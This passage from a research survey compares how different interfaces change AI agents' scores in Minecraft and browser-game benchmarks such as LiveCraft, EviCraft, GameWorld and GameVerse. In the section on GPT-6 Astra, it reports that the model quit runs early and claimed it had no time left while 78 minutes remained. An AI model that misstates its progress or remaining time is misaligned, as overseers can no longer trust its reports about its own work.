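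Fan and colleagues wanted the same observations and actions for every task, so that one agent could learn many of them. That is a good reason not to design new controls for each task, but it does not require a crafting command, because a keyboard and mouse also work for every task. They supplied data alongside the image to give agents the same information as human players. This is reasonable for health and inventory, which players can look up. The cube of surrounding blocks is harder to justify, since it includes blocks behind the agent that a player would have to turn around to see. Fan and colleagues excluded from the benchmark a sensor that names every block in view, because they considered it privileged information.

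Voyager had no image input because the GPT-4 version available at the time did not accept images. This does not explain why it used high-level commands, since a text model can also write key presses. Cost and speed are better reasons. A person needs 1,390 actions to make a wooden tool, and at one query per action, that is almost nine times Voyager's entire limit of 160 rounds. This justifies commands that last longer, but not a function that finds ore through rock.

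Wang and colleagues also wanted to study planning rather than vision or motor control, and their tests suggest that they did so within their own interface. Replacing GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random order reduced the number of different items found by 93%, and removing the checker reduced it by 73%. The functions stayed the same in these tests, so the losses came from changing how tasks were chosen and results were checked. However, the macros choose routes and look up recipes, so the results cover only part of the planning a player does.

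The interface also limited which tasks Voyager attempted. In the prompt, Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid building and placing things, because checking the result would require seeing the screen. When they had Voyager build a house, people had to look at the structure and describe the errors.

Baker and colleagues gave VPT images of 128 × 128 pixels to save computing power, after finding that menus became illegible at smaller sizes. The choice was sensible, but the agent's failures may be partly due to an image much coarser than what a human player sees.

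VPT's approach also made keyboard-and-mouse training data much cheaper. Players were paid $20 an hour, so recording 70,000 hours directly would have cost $1.4 million. VPT estimates that about 100 hours, costing $2,000, would have been enough to train a useful labelling model. Computing remained expensive, as the main imitation run took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

Later benchmarks moved towards agents that see the game. *MCU* (2023) offers 3,452 basic tasks that researchers can combine, and *MineExplorer* (2026) tests exploration with less reliance on Minecraft-specific knowledge. LiveCraft's main setting uses keyboard and mouse, and Xie and colleagues report that the best model in that setting scored 30.3 out of 100 on the survival stages.

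## LiveCraft and the separate effects of text and tools

The scores of MineDojo, VPT and Voyager cannot show what an interface contributes. LiveCraft, from November 2026, comes much closer by running the same models on the same Minecraft tasks through several interfaces. In one experiment, it also separately changes what the agent sees and how it acts, whereas StarBench changed both together.

Eight survival stages follow the usual route to the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss: gathering wood and building a shelter, making stone tools, making iron tools, mining diamonds, collecting resources in a dangerous underworld called the Nether, searching for a buried stronghold, opening the portal inside it, and fighting the dragon. Each stage starts in a prepared world with the equipment it requires, so an agent that cannot mine diamonds can still attempt the dragon. In a separate task, the mainline,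 the agent starts with nothing and has ten hours to kill the dragon. The benchmark also has 70 maps built by Minecraft players, with mazes, puzzles, fights and courses of difficult jumps. The default set contains 29 tasks: the eight stages, the mainline and 20 of the maps.

A program called the verifier reads the game's internal state and records each checkpoint the agent passes, such as obtaining an item or entering the Nether. The agent cannot see the verifier or the state it reads. Each stage has 7 to 15 checkpoints, and the score is the percentage passed. The agent solves a stage only if it passes all of them within two hours. Dying sends the character back to its starting point without removing credit, but 50 deaths end the run.

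### Three interfaces and two clocks

The Screen interface uses direct control. The model receives a screenshot of 960 × 540 pixels and can hold keys, turn the camera or click for up to 20 seconds of game time before it gets the next screenshot. Between calls to the model, the software releases the keys and the character stands still.

The Basic tools replace the screenshot with text and the keyboard with named actions, such as mining one block, walking to a point or crafting one recipe. Xie and colleagues designed them to approximate what an ordinary player can do nearby. For example, the agent can mine a block only if it is visible and within 4.5 blocks. The tools also look up recipes, keep a map of explored areas and store notes.

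The Macro tools carry out whole routines. One finds, reaches, mines and picks up a given number of blocks, another crafts an item and all its ingredients, and several fight the dragon. Background routines make the character eat and avoid danger while the model is reasoning. The Macro tools also report every block the game has loaded around the character, including ore buried in rock.

Each interface is tested with both a real-time clock and a paused clock. The real-time clock keeps the game world running while the model generates a response, while the paused clock runs it only during an action. The two-hour limit applies to real time in both cases.

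Xie and colleagues tested four models at medium reasoning effort. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents, and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The table shows their mean scores on the eight stages.

| Interface and clock | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
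| Screen, real time | 27.7 | 12.8 | 30.3 | 11.5 |
| Screen, paused | 21.0 | 21.4 | 38.4 | 15.8 |
| Basic, real time | 48.0 | 35.0 | 51.2 | 28.6 |
| Basic, paused | 70.5 | 45.2 | 81.0 | 75.7 |
| Macro, real time | 95.5 | 94.2 | 98.9 | 80.6 |
| Macro, paused | 95.5 | 83.8 | 94.1 | 87.2 |

No system solved any of the 29 default tasks from the screen in real time. Claude Opus 5.5 solved three of the 50 maps outside the default set, and the other systems solved none. With Macro tools in real time, each system solved five to seven of the eight stages.

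The agents that played from the screen earned most of their points in the first two stages and in the search for the stronghold. Three of them scored 50 on that search without reaching the stronghold, because half of its checkpoints only require making and throwing Eyes of Ender, items that fly towards a stronghold. In real time, no system scored above 20 on iron tools, diamonds or the Nether, and none passed a checkpoint in the last two stages.

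Only one run on the mainline killed the dragon, and it used Claude Opus 5.5 with Macro tools and a paused clock. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents also killed the dragon, using programs they wrote with Mineflayer, a software library for Minecraft bots. The agents took 27 hours and died 605 times.

### Changing one thing at a time

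Moving from Screen to Basic replaces screenshots with text, and the keyboard and mouse with tools. To separate the effects of these two changes, Xie and colleagues also tested text with keyboard and mouse, and screenshots with the Basic tools' actions, under the paused clock. A fifth condition kept the screenshots and keyboard and added a short text description of the character's state. The table gives the stage means.

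| System | Screenshots with keyboard | Screenshots and read-out with keyboard | Text with keyboard | Screenshots with tools | Text with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.0 | 30.7 | 42.2 | 29.8 | 70.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 21.4 | 23.7 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 45.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.4 | 55.8 | 38.6 | 32.6 | 81.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15.8 | 22.7 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 75.7 |

For Claude Opus 5.5, replacing the screenshots with text made almost no difference (38.4 to 38.6), and replacing the keyboard with tools lowered its score to 32.6. Making both changes raised it to 81.0. If the two effects simply added up, the score with both would have been 38.4 + 0.2 − 5.8 = 32.8. The difference between the real score and this prediction is the interaction:

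81.0 − 38.6 − 32.6 + 38.4 = 48.2

A positive interaction means that text and tools together help more than the sum of their separate effects. The same calculation for all four systems gives the following results.

| System | Text alone | Tools alone | Interaction | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +21.2 | +8.8 | +19.5 | +49.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +23.7 | +3.0 | −2.9 | +23.8 |
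| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.2 | −5.8 | +48.2 | +42.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +11.9 | +0.2 | +47.8 | +59.9 |

Claude's gain therefore can't be meaningfully divided into a share from seeing and a share from acting, because the split depends on which is added first. Adding the text first appears to raise the score by 0.2 points, and the tools then add 42.4. Adding the tools first appears to lower the score by 5.8 points, and the text then adds 48.4. An experiment like StarBench's would have measured only the total gain of 42.6 points.

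The two mixed conditions each leave a difficult step to the model. With text and a keyboard, the text gives a tree's exact position, but the agent must work out how to get there. If the tree is 4 blocks south and 3 blocks east of a character facing south, the agent has to turn about 37 degrees left and hold the forward key long enough to walk 5 blocks. With screenshots and tools, the software does the aiming and timing, but the agent must select its target by pixel coordinates in the image. The server then picks the first block or creature in line with that pixel.

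With text, an agent using tools can copy a target's position from the description into its command without grounding it in the image, but with screenshots it still needs that grounding. This may be why tools alone changed so little, and it fits the small gap that Ouyang and colleagues found in GameWorld between key presses and named actions.

GLM-5.3-Flash is the exception, as text more than doubled its score but tools then added only 0.1 points. It ran out of time in six of its eight stage runs with text and tools, so slow speed may have limited its score more than poor control of the character did.

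### How far the interaction can be trusted

Text and tools can show a positive interaction without depending on each other in any special way, because improvements multiply when success requires several steps in a row, as in the earlier example of reading, deciding and clicking. Text alone multiplied DeepSeek's score by 2.01 and tools alone multiplied it by 1.42, which together predict a score of about 59.9. The actual score was 70.5, so multiplication accounts for nearly half of the 19.5-point interaction and leaves more than 10 points unexplained. For Claude and GPT-6 Astra, multiplication predicts 32.8 and 28.1, far below their actual scores of 81.0 and 75.7.

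Chance is a bigger problem for the smaller figures. Xie and colleagues ran each task once per setting, so each mean comes from eight runs, and one stage can change it a lot. DeepSeek's mean from the screen was 27.7 in real time and 21.0 when the game paused. The whole drop came from one stage, stone tools and food, where its score fell from 76.9 to 23.1.

The interaction combines four such means, so it is less certain than any of them. If each mean typically varies by 5 points by chance, independently of the others, the interaction varies by about 10. On that assumption, GLM's −2.9 could easily be due to chance and DeepSeek's 19.5 is suggestive, while the other two systems' interactions of almost 50 points are too large to attribute to chance.

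The condition with screenshots and tools also has a technical disadvantage. The Basic tools control a bot that has no game window, so a separate spectator program draws the picture. This program cannot show the usual display of health and carried items, so the harness replaces it with a strip along the bottom. The harness sends the contents of chests and the inventory as separate images. If this unfamiliar view lowered scores, it also inflated the interaction. But even if it lowered Claude's score by 10 points, the interaction would still be 38.2, by far the largest part of the gain.

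GPT-6 Astra's results require more caution because it tends to stop early. It ended all 16 of its Screen stage runs itself, after 5 to 56 of the 120 minutes allowed. After one run, it wrote that it could not finish making iron tools "before the run ended", although 78 minutes remained. Xie and colleagues conclude that its low scores come from early stopping, and that it gets as far as the other systems when it keeps playing. On the mainline, for instance, it scored 7.9 with Basic tools in real time, where it stopped after 31 minutes, and 43.4 with the paused clock, where it used the full ten hours.

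Stopping cannot be the whole explanation for the stages. Under the paused clock, GPT-6 Astra scored 15.8 in about 75 turns per run from the screen, and 75.7 in about 74 turns with Basic tools. The number of turns was nearly the same, so the interface clearly mattered. It is unknown what a longer Screen run would have achieved. The model does persist in other set-ups. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, it got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour Minecraft test, although it farmed potatoes for several hours after a creeper, an exploding monster, blew it up.

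### Adding a read-out to the picture

The state read-out lists the character's position, direction, health, hunger and inventory, and the block it is pointing at, but does not describe the surroundings. Adding the read-out to the screenshots raised every system's score, by 17.4 points for Claude, 9.7 for DeepSeek, 6.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.3 for GLM. With the read-out, Claude also solved the stage for stone tools and food, which no system solved from screenshots alone.

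Claude scored 55.8 with screenshots and the read-out but only 38.6 with the full text description and no screenshots. Xie and colleagues infer that it used information in the screenshots that the text left out, such as the layout of the terrain. The other three systems did better with the full text and no screenshots, even though they also lost the view of the terrain. This resembles the split in BALROG, where adding images hurt several models but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

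The gain from the read-out may reflect both better reading of the screen and extra information. Health and hunger are on the screen, but exact coordinates are not, and the full inventory is visible only when the player takes extra actions to open its window. The results do not show which of these items helped. Testing a read-out limited to what the screenshot already displays would separate the two effects.

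Xie and colleagues did not test screenshots, text and tools together. Claude, which benefited from both kinds of observation, might well score above 81.0 with all three.

### What pausing changed

Systems that play from the screen in real time stand still for long periods. The average gap between the end of one action and the start of the next ranged from 14 to 44 seconds of game time, depending on the system, which is long enough for a zombie to kill an idle character. Xie and colleagues therefore also slowed the game to half and quarter speed. The table gives the stage mean at each speed, followed by deaths per hour of game time.

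| System | Full speed | Half speed | Quarter speed | Paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.7 / 19.9 | 23.9 / 11.0 | 25.0 / 12.8 | 21.0 / 7.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.8 / 5.4 | 23.9 / 15.7 | 22.9 / 12.7 | 21.4 / 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 / 8.2 | 34.5 / 8.1 | 34.0 / 5.9 | 38.4 / 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.5 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 21.5 | 16.6 / 5.1 | 15.8 / 6.9 |

No system solved a stage from the screen at any speed. Pausing raised three of the four scores, but by no more than 8.6 points. Slow thinking is therefore not the main reason these agents fail when they play from the screen.

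Across all four systems, pausing the game reduced deaths from 10.5 to 5.7 per hour of game time, but the two rates cover rather different activities. GLM took about 145 turns per real-time run, with 44 seconds between calls, so its character stood idle for nearly all of the 107 minutes that passed in the game. Its paused runs covered only three minutes of game time on average, and its character was acting throughout. GLM's death rate was twice as high in the paused runs, perhaps because moving around is more dangerous than standing still, but the paused rate is based on only about five deaths.

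The slower speeds produced no steady trend. At half speed, GPT-6 Astra died more than twice as often per game hour as at full speed. It played longer before quitting and left long gaps between calls, so its character often stood among monsters. Ninety of its 92 deaths happened in the last three stages.

Pausing helped much more with the Basic tools. It raised Claude's mean by 29.8 points, DeepSeek's by 22.5, GPT-6 Astra's by 47.1 and GLM's by 10.2. A plausible reason is that outdated positions do more harm to an agent that can act on exact positions than to one that cannot find or reach its target. With Macro tools, pausing made no consistent difference, since background routines already protect the character while the model thinks. How much slow thinking hurts performance thus depends on the interface, and most of the effect would have been missed if pausing had been tested only from the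 screen.

### Why the macros help little on other maps

In real time, replacing Basic tools with Macro tools raised the average stage score of the four systems from 40.7 to 92.3. On the 20 default maps, the same change raised the average only from 20.7 to 25.3. Claude gained 11.2 points on the maps, and the other three gained less than four each.

The macros handle tasks that come up in ordinary survival play. A routine that locates a stronghold or crafts a pickaxe with all its ingredients helps the agent a great deal in reaching the dragon, but it is useless in a maze where the agent has to find a hidden button. The high stage scores therefore partly reflect the work of the programmers who wrote the routines. The maps are a better test of what the model can do without the right command prepared in advance.

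Basic tools transferred better because walking, looking and using objects matter on almost any map. Xie and colleagues divided the 20 maps by how quickly players must make decisions. On the 14 slower maps, such as mazes and puzzles, Basic tools raised the real-time average from 9.6 to 28.0, and pausing added nothing. On the six fast maps, which involve jumps, falls or fights, the real-time average was at most 5 with every interface. Pausing raised it to 11.2 with Basic tools and 7.7 with Macro tools, but left it at 1.9 with direct control from the screen.

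Even the faster maps test different abilities. On one jumping course, every agent playing from the screen in real time scored zero, and those that Xie and colleagues examined missed the opening jumps or died there. Basic tools raised the average score to 9.0. On a map with waves of monsters, the same tools lowered the average from 15.0 to 6.3. Two agents playing that map from the screen died without realizing that they had to survive the waves, a mistake that more precise controls would not correct.

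### Seeing through rock

The Macro tools provide both hidden state and routines, and LiveCraft has no condition that separates their effects. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang et al., 2026), a Minecraft benchmark, measures the value of hidden state directly by having agents use the same macros in the same worlds under two rules. Under the visible rule, the model and its tools have access only to what the character has recently seen or touched. Under the loaded rule, they have access to every block and creature in the area the game has loaded, as the tools of agents such as Voyager do. The game pauses during model inference under both rules.

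The survival score is the value of the most advanced milestone reached, up to 300, so it is not comparable with LiveCraft's percentages. Yi and colleagues ran each model five times in each of ten worlds. Knowing the loaded blocks raised the scores of five of the six models by 32.2 to 43.6 points. The smallest model gained 10.0 points, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, the two models that LiveCraft also tested, each found a diamond in 32% of runs under the visible rule. Under the loaded rule, DeepSeek found one in 90% of runs and GLM in 76%.

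The rule affected scores more than the choice among the stronger models did. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the six, scored 154.4 under the visible rule. Three mid-sized models, including DeepSeek and GLM, scored between 168.6 and 177.8 when given information about the loaded blocks.

Several checks link the gain to finding hidden things. Letting agents see through solid blocks, while keeping the limits on range and memory, closed 93% of the gap for DeepSeek and 96% for GLM. DeepSeek also played separate stages in one world. In stages where nothing hidden had to be found, it completed 148 of 150 runs under the visible rule and 149 under the loaded rule. In stages that required finding iron, diamonds, obsidian, a fortress or the portal, it completed 41 of 150 under the visible rule and 125 under the loaded rule. People with the same commands and visible information completed the diamond stage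 in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 for DeepSeek, so the search was difficult but possible.

Filtering the text that a model reads is not enough to remove this advantage. Yi and colleagues tested a version in which the model read only about visible blocks, but the tools could access the loaded ones. The tools' access alone recovered 70% of the gap for DeepSeek and 98% for GLM.

LiveCraft's Basic tools are stricter because they mine only visible blocks and their text omits hidden ones. Access to buried ore therefore cannot explain the large interaction between text and tools. But Xie and colleagues list no visibility limit for the tool that walks the agent to a point, so its routes may depend on terrain the agent has never seen.

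The Basic text also seems to cover blocks in every direction, while a screenshot shows only what lies ahead. EviCraft's visible rule normally lets agents see in all directions, and narrowing their view to a 110-degree cone lowered DeepSeek's score by 12.8 points and its rate of finding a diamond from 32% to 10%. Some of the benefit of text in LiveCraft may therefore come from not having to turn around, rather than from not having to interpret a picture.

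## GameWorld and the choice between key presses and named actions

In LiveCraft, giving agents tools while they still worked from screenshots changed little. GameWorld, which Ouyang and colleagues released in April 2026, tests a similar change across many more games. Five models played all its tasks twice, seeing only screenshots, once with key presses and mouse clicks and once with named actions.

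GameWorld has 34 browser games with five tasks each, or 170 in total. The games include endless runners such as *Temple Run 2*, platform games, arcade games such as *Pac-Man*, puzzles such as *2048* and Minesweeper, and a few simulations, including one about running a shop. An agent has 100 actions per task. The game pauses while the model thinks, and each action lasts a fixed time, usually 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

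After every step, a program reads the game's internal state, such as the number of coins or the character's position. The agent never sees this information. The success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent reaches the target, and progress measures how close it came:

progress = (best score reached − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

Progress is always between 0 and 1. An agent that has to mine ten blocks and mines nine has made 90% progress but has not succeeded. If the character dies, the game restarts and the agent continues with its remaining actions, keeping the progress from its best attempt.

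### Five models under both interfaces

The table gives average progress in percent for the whole benchmark and for the seven puzzle games. A positive difference means the model did better with named actions.

| Model | All games, keys | All games, named | Difference | Puzzles, keys | Puzzles, named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3 | 39.3 | +1.0 | 43.8 | 51.5 | +7.7 |
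| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 33.6 | 35.4 | +1.8 | 35.6 | 39.1 | +3.5 |
| Seed-1.8 | 39.8 | 39.0 | −0.8 | 52.0 | 48.7 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4 | 30.8 | −0.6 | 29.7 | 33.3 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8 | 30.6 | −0.2 | 27.6 | 26.1 | −1.5 |

Across all games, two models did slightly better with named actions and three did slightly worse. The average difference is 0.2 points.

To measure how much scores vary by chance, Ouyang and colleagues ran the full benchmark ten times with each of the last two models under each interface. The standard deviation of progress was 1.1 points for the 30B model under both interfaces. For the 235B model, it was 0.7 points with keys and 0.5 with named actions. If the other models vary about as much as the 30B model, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so even the 1.8-point gain of Qwen3-VL-Plus could easily be due to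 chance.

The averages over ten runs are more precise. The 30B model scored 0.2 points lower with named actions than with key presses (30.7 against 30.9), and the 235B model scored 0.3 points lower (30.1 against 30.4). The 95% margins of error are roughly 1.0 and 0.6 points, so any benefit of named actions for these two models is very probably below one point.

These two models also give the cleanest comparison because their prompts have them write a short sentence of reasoning before every action under both interfaces. The prompts for the other three ask for a short rationale with each named action but not with each key press, so the differences between their results under the two interfaces could partly come from the rationale.

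Two computer science postgraduates played the same tasks, with a limit of 100 key presses or clicks per task. The novice, who had never seen the games, reached 64.1% progress, and the other, who had practised, reached 82.6%. The best agent, Gemini 3 Flash with named actions, reached 41.9%. Two people are too few for a precise human average, but the novice's lead over every agent is more than ten times the largest difference between interfaces. The novice played without named actions, so a lack of them cannot explain why the agents made less progress.

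GameWorld has no random player as a baseline, so it is unclear how much progress an agent could make by pressing keys at random. Some of the scores may be close to that level. In the eight runner games, every agent scored between 49% and 56%, from the weakest open model to the strongest commercial one. Since scores in these games barely differ between models, they may also not reveal a real difference between key presses and named actions.

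### The larger gaps in puzzles

Claude's 7.7-point gain in puzzles came from solving only two more of the 35 tasks (nine instead of seven), plus some partial progress. Seed-1.8 did worse with named actions in the same games.

Scores for a single genre also vary more than overall scores because they cover fewer tasks. If a full run varies by about one point, a run of 35 tasks would vary by about √(170/35), or 2.2 points, and the difference between two such runs by about 3.1. Claude's gain is about 2.5 times that. But five models and five genres give 25 such differences, so the chance that at least one is this large by luck is roughly one in four. The true chance is probably higher because two of the puzzles, *Hextris* and *Wordle*, are among the games whose scores varied most between reruns. There are large gaps in other genres too, as Seed-1.8 gained 7.8 points in simulations with named actions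 but lost 5.7 in platform games.

Among the puzzles, Minesweeper is where named actions could most plausibly affect the score. An agent using the mouse has to click the right pixel coordinates, while one using named actions gives the cell's name, from a1 to i9, and the parser supplies the coordinates. The model no longer has to point precisely, but it has to work out the cell's row and column, which it can also get wrong. Minesweeper alone could explain Claude's whole gain in puzzles only if named actions had raised its score in that game by 7 × 7.7, or about 54 points.

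### Why the gap nearly vanishes

In most of these games, a named action stands for a single key. To slide the tiles left in *2048*, an agent using the keyboard presses the left arrow, while an agent using named actions calls "move_left". The prompt describes both as "Slide all tiles left". In *Flappy Bird*, "flap" stands for the space bar. Jumping right in the Mario game takes two keys, but an agent using the keyboard may press them together as one action.

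Not knowing what the keys do may have held back StarBench's agents. The prompt also removes this difficulty by listing the legal keys for every game and explaining almost all of them. The harness accepts some variations in key names, such as "left" for the left arrow key, and fixes how long each key stays down.

GameWorld requires little pointing. Only two of its 34 games, Minesweeper and a Minecraft clone, require the mouse during play, and in the clone the player mines whatever is at the centre of the screen. StarBench's agents lost many of their turns to clicks that missed, an error that can't happen with key presses. Because GameWorld's near-zero difference comes mostly from games played with keys, it is very weak evidence about how agents perform when they have to specify screen positions.

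Named actions leave the rest of the task unchanged. Neither interface adds text or detected objects, so an agent that misjudges the distance to a pipe in *Flappy Bird* will flap too late with either one. Ouyang and colleagues grouped the games by the ability they mainly require, and both kinds of agent did poorly in the group for basic control and timing. In *Core Ball*, one of the games in that group, the player fires balls into a rotating core without hitting those already there, and calling the action "shoot" instead of pressing the space bar does not help the agent decide when to fire.

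The two lists of actions don't match exactly. The named actions always include waiting, but the list of legal keys omits it in 19 games. In *GeoDash*, where the character runs automatically and has to jump over spikes, the only key listed is the one for jumping, so an agent that took the list literally would jump at every step. A few mismatches go the other way. In *Breakout*, for example, only the keyboard list includes launching the ball. Since the missing option to wait affects far more games, the mismatches should favour named actions on balance, but named actions have no clear advantage in the overall scores.

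### Memory, invalid actions and real time

GameWorld's harness can add earlier rounds to the prompt, each with its screenshot, reasoning and action. Ouyang and colleagues varied the number of these rounds for Qwen3-VL-235B and found opposite effects under the two interfaces.

| Earlier rounds in the prompt | Progress, keys | Progress, named | Input tokens, keys | Input tokens, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
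| 0 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 1,891 | 1,278 |
| 1 | 29.0 | 30.1 | 3,771 | 2,171 |
| 2 | 28.7 | 30.6 | 5,627 | 3,052 |

GameWorld suggests that a history of named actions keeps its meaning, while a history of key presses is harder to interpret and becomes a distraction. This is plausible for a long series of clicks, but "left arrow" is hardly less clear than "move_left", especially when the prompt explains the keys. The amount of text could also explain the difference, because two rounds of history add about 3,700 tokens with keys and only 1,800 with named actions.

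The rise of 0.6 points with named actions is well within the variation between reruns. The fall of 1.6 points with keys is more suggestive, but confirming it would require repeated runs. Two rounds of history clearly lengthened each step, from 5.5 to 8.6 seconds with named actions and from 7.2 to 12.8 seconds with keys.

Invalid actions were rare under both interfaces, averaging 0.8%, and most agents produced almost none. The main exception was GLM-4.6V, which played only with named actions and had a rate of 8.3%. Among the five models in the comparison, only Qwen3-VL-30B had a noticeable difference between interfaces, with 2.7% for named actions and less than 0.1% for keys. Nearly all of its invalid answers contained no usable command, for instance because the reasoning ran on until the answer was cut off. The harness ignores invalid actions, so a few do little damage.

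Unlike StarBench, GameWorld counts a click on the wrong spot as valid as long as the game allows clicking, so these low rates are not evidence of good aim.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested the two open Qwen models with the game running while they think. The interface again made little difference.

| Model | Seconds per step, keys | Progress, keys | Seconds per step, named | Progress, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
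| Qwen3-VL-235B | 6.2 | 33.2 | 6.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 2.4 | 33.0 | 3.4 | 32.9 |

All four scores are higher than the same agents' scores with pausing, but this does not mean that the models play better under time pressure. A paused run of 100 actions covers 20 to 50 seconds of play, while an unpaused run of 100 steps, at 6.2 seconds each, covers more than ten minutes. The unpaused agent has far more time to score, and if it dies, it restarts and can try again to beat its best progress. Ouyang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two settings.

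### GameVerse's much larger gap

*GameVerse* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026), a benchmark of 15 well-known games from tic-tac-toe to *Red Dead Redemption 2*, appears to contradict GameWorld. It mainly tested whether models improve after watching videos of their own failures and of expert play. For four of the games, it also compared named actions with on-screen control. Before any videos, four models averaged 50.5 out of 100 with named actions and 33.5 with on-screen control.

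The average for each game varies with what the named action replaces.

| Game | On-screen control | Named actions | What the agent no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 72.5 | 78.1 | Click one of nine squares |
| *Angry Birds* | 19.0 | 49.1 | Drag a slingshot in the right direction and by the right distance |
| *Slay the Spire* | 5.0 | 21.6 | Drag a card onto an enemy |
| *Plants vs. Zombies* | 37.5 | 53.1 | Click resources and place plants on the right part of the lawn |

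All four games are played with a mouse. The gap is smallest in tic-tac-toe, where the targets are few and large, and largest in *Angry Birds*, where the named action takes an angle and power and the software calculates the mouse drag. Named actions help when they replace pointing and dragging but make little difference when they replace a key press, so GameVerse's results don't contradict GameWorld's.

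GameWorld and GameVerse also tested different types of model. GameWorld compared interfaces only for models that could already operate a computer, while GameVerse included GPT-4o, which was very poor at pointing. But the choice of models cannot fully explain their different results. GameVerse also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which belongs to a family that GameWorld tested and was trained by its developers to operate graphical interfaces. It gained nothing from named actions in tic-tac-toe or *Slay the Spire*, but gained 17.6 points in *Angry Birds* and 20.8 in *Plants vs. Zombies*.

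Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to models that choose the right action but cannot turn it into precise coordinates. In tic-tac-toe, for example, one model correctly chose to block its opponent at C2 but clicked C3. In *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which the player fights up through a tower, models aimed at pillars and other scenery instead of enemies. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash never got past the first of the game's 51 floors when using the mouse.

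Some errors come from the coordinate scale. Models trained on graphical interfaces often answered on a scale from 0 to 1000 even when the prompt asked for pixels, the same mismatch that PointerBench found. In another game, *Scene Investigators*, when the researchers resized the window to 1000 × 1000 pixels, the Qwen models clicked buttons much more accurately. Converting coordinates better in the harness might therefore close part of the gap without changing the model.

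Named actions can also make a game easier in ways unrelated to knowing the right move. A random player scored 0 in *Angry Birds* with the mouse and 7.4 with named actions, probably because a shoot command launches a bird whatever its angle and power, while random mouse input may never pull the slingshot. In *Slay the Spire*, the named actions run through software from Orak, whose own agents work from text. If the models also received some of that text, the gap in this game would partly reflect help with perception.

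Each average comes from only a few attempts, from three per model in *Slay the Spire* to ten in tic-tac-toe. The small difference in tic-tac-toe could be chance. The overall result is more reliable because named actions scored higher in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and game, though one of those differences was only 0.1 points.

The interface also affected how much the models gained from the videos. Averaged over the same games, scores rose by 8.2 points with named actions and 4.2 with on-screen control. Most of the difference came from *Angry Birds*, where the expert video shows how to clear the same levels the model has to play. Knowing which pillar to hit helps little if the model can't aim the slingshot.

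Response speed mattered more in GameVerse than in GameWorld's real-time test. In *Plants vs. Zombies* with named actions, the slower reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Seed-1.8 averaged about 85 when the game paused while they responded and about 35 when it kept running. The faster GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B fell only from 57 to 49. GameWorld tested only two models in real time, and both answered within a few seconds, so it could have missed the effect of slower responses.

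GameVerse also supports both kinds of control in four keyboard games, *2048*, *Snake*, *Baba Is You* and a maze game, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not compare the two there. If pointing and dragging account for most of the 17-point gap, the gap should nearly disappear in these games.

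## Memory, image tools and self-written code

In the earlier benchmarks, help mostly meant describing the game to the agent or carrying out its commands. An agent can also look back at old screenshots, enlarge part of one, or write a program that finds enemies. This kind of help reveals no hidden state, and the agent still plays from the screen, so it doesn't fit neatly under either direct or tool-assisted control. The important distinction is what the agent gains, which may be information (facts about the game it could not otherwise see), memory (access to what it has already seen or worked out), or computation (work such as measuring or searching that happens outside the model).

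### Modules that switch on and off

Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *lmgame-Bench*, tested 13 models on six games, using a harness with separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning.

The perception module turns the image into text. In four grid-based games, it reads the board from the game's program and lists each object with its coordinates, such as "Box at (2,3)". In *Super Mario Bros.* and the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*, OpenAI's model o3 describes the picture instead. The memory module records recent states and moves and adds "reflections", lessons that o3 draws from the game so far. The reasoning module is a choice between models that reason at length before answering and models that don't. The main results list no model in both settings, so they cannot show how much reasoning adds.

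The 2025 version of *lmgame-Bench* gives scores with and without the perception and memory modules. The table averages these scores over the ten models that accept images.

| Game | Source of the text | Random play | No modules | Both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Game's program | 0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| *Tetris* | Game's program | 10.2 | 15.5 | 21.1 |
| *2048* | Game's program | 100.4 | 96.3 | 114.1 |
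| *Candy Crush* | Game's program | 116.5 | 91.7 | 309.2 |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | o3 | 987 | 1,408 | 1,697 |
| *Ace Attorney* | o3 | 0 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

The average model did worse than random play in *Candy Crush* and *2048* without the modules. Adding them raised scores significantly in every game except *Super Mario Bros.*, where four of the ten models did worse with them.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a text list of the board's contents raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 1.0 to 6.0 and o4-mini's from 1.3 to 5.3, while the memory module alone changed neither score. The board is fully visible, so the list adds no hidden information, but models that have it don't need to interpret the image. With both modules, Grok 3 mini, which cannot take images, scored 5.7, more than every other model except o3.

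The memory module had its clearest effect in *2048*, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles.

| Model, *2048* | No modules | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
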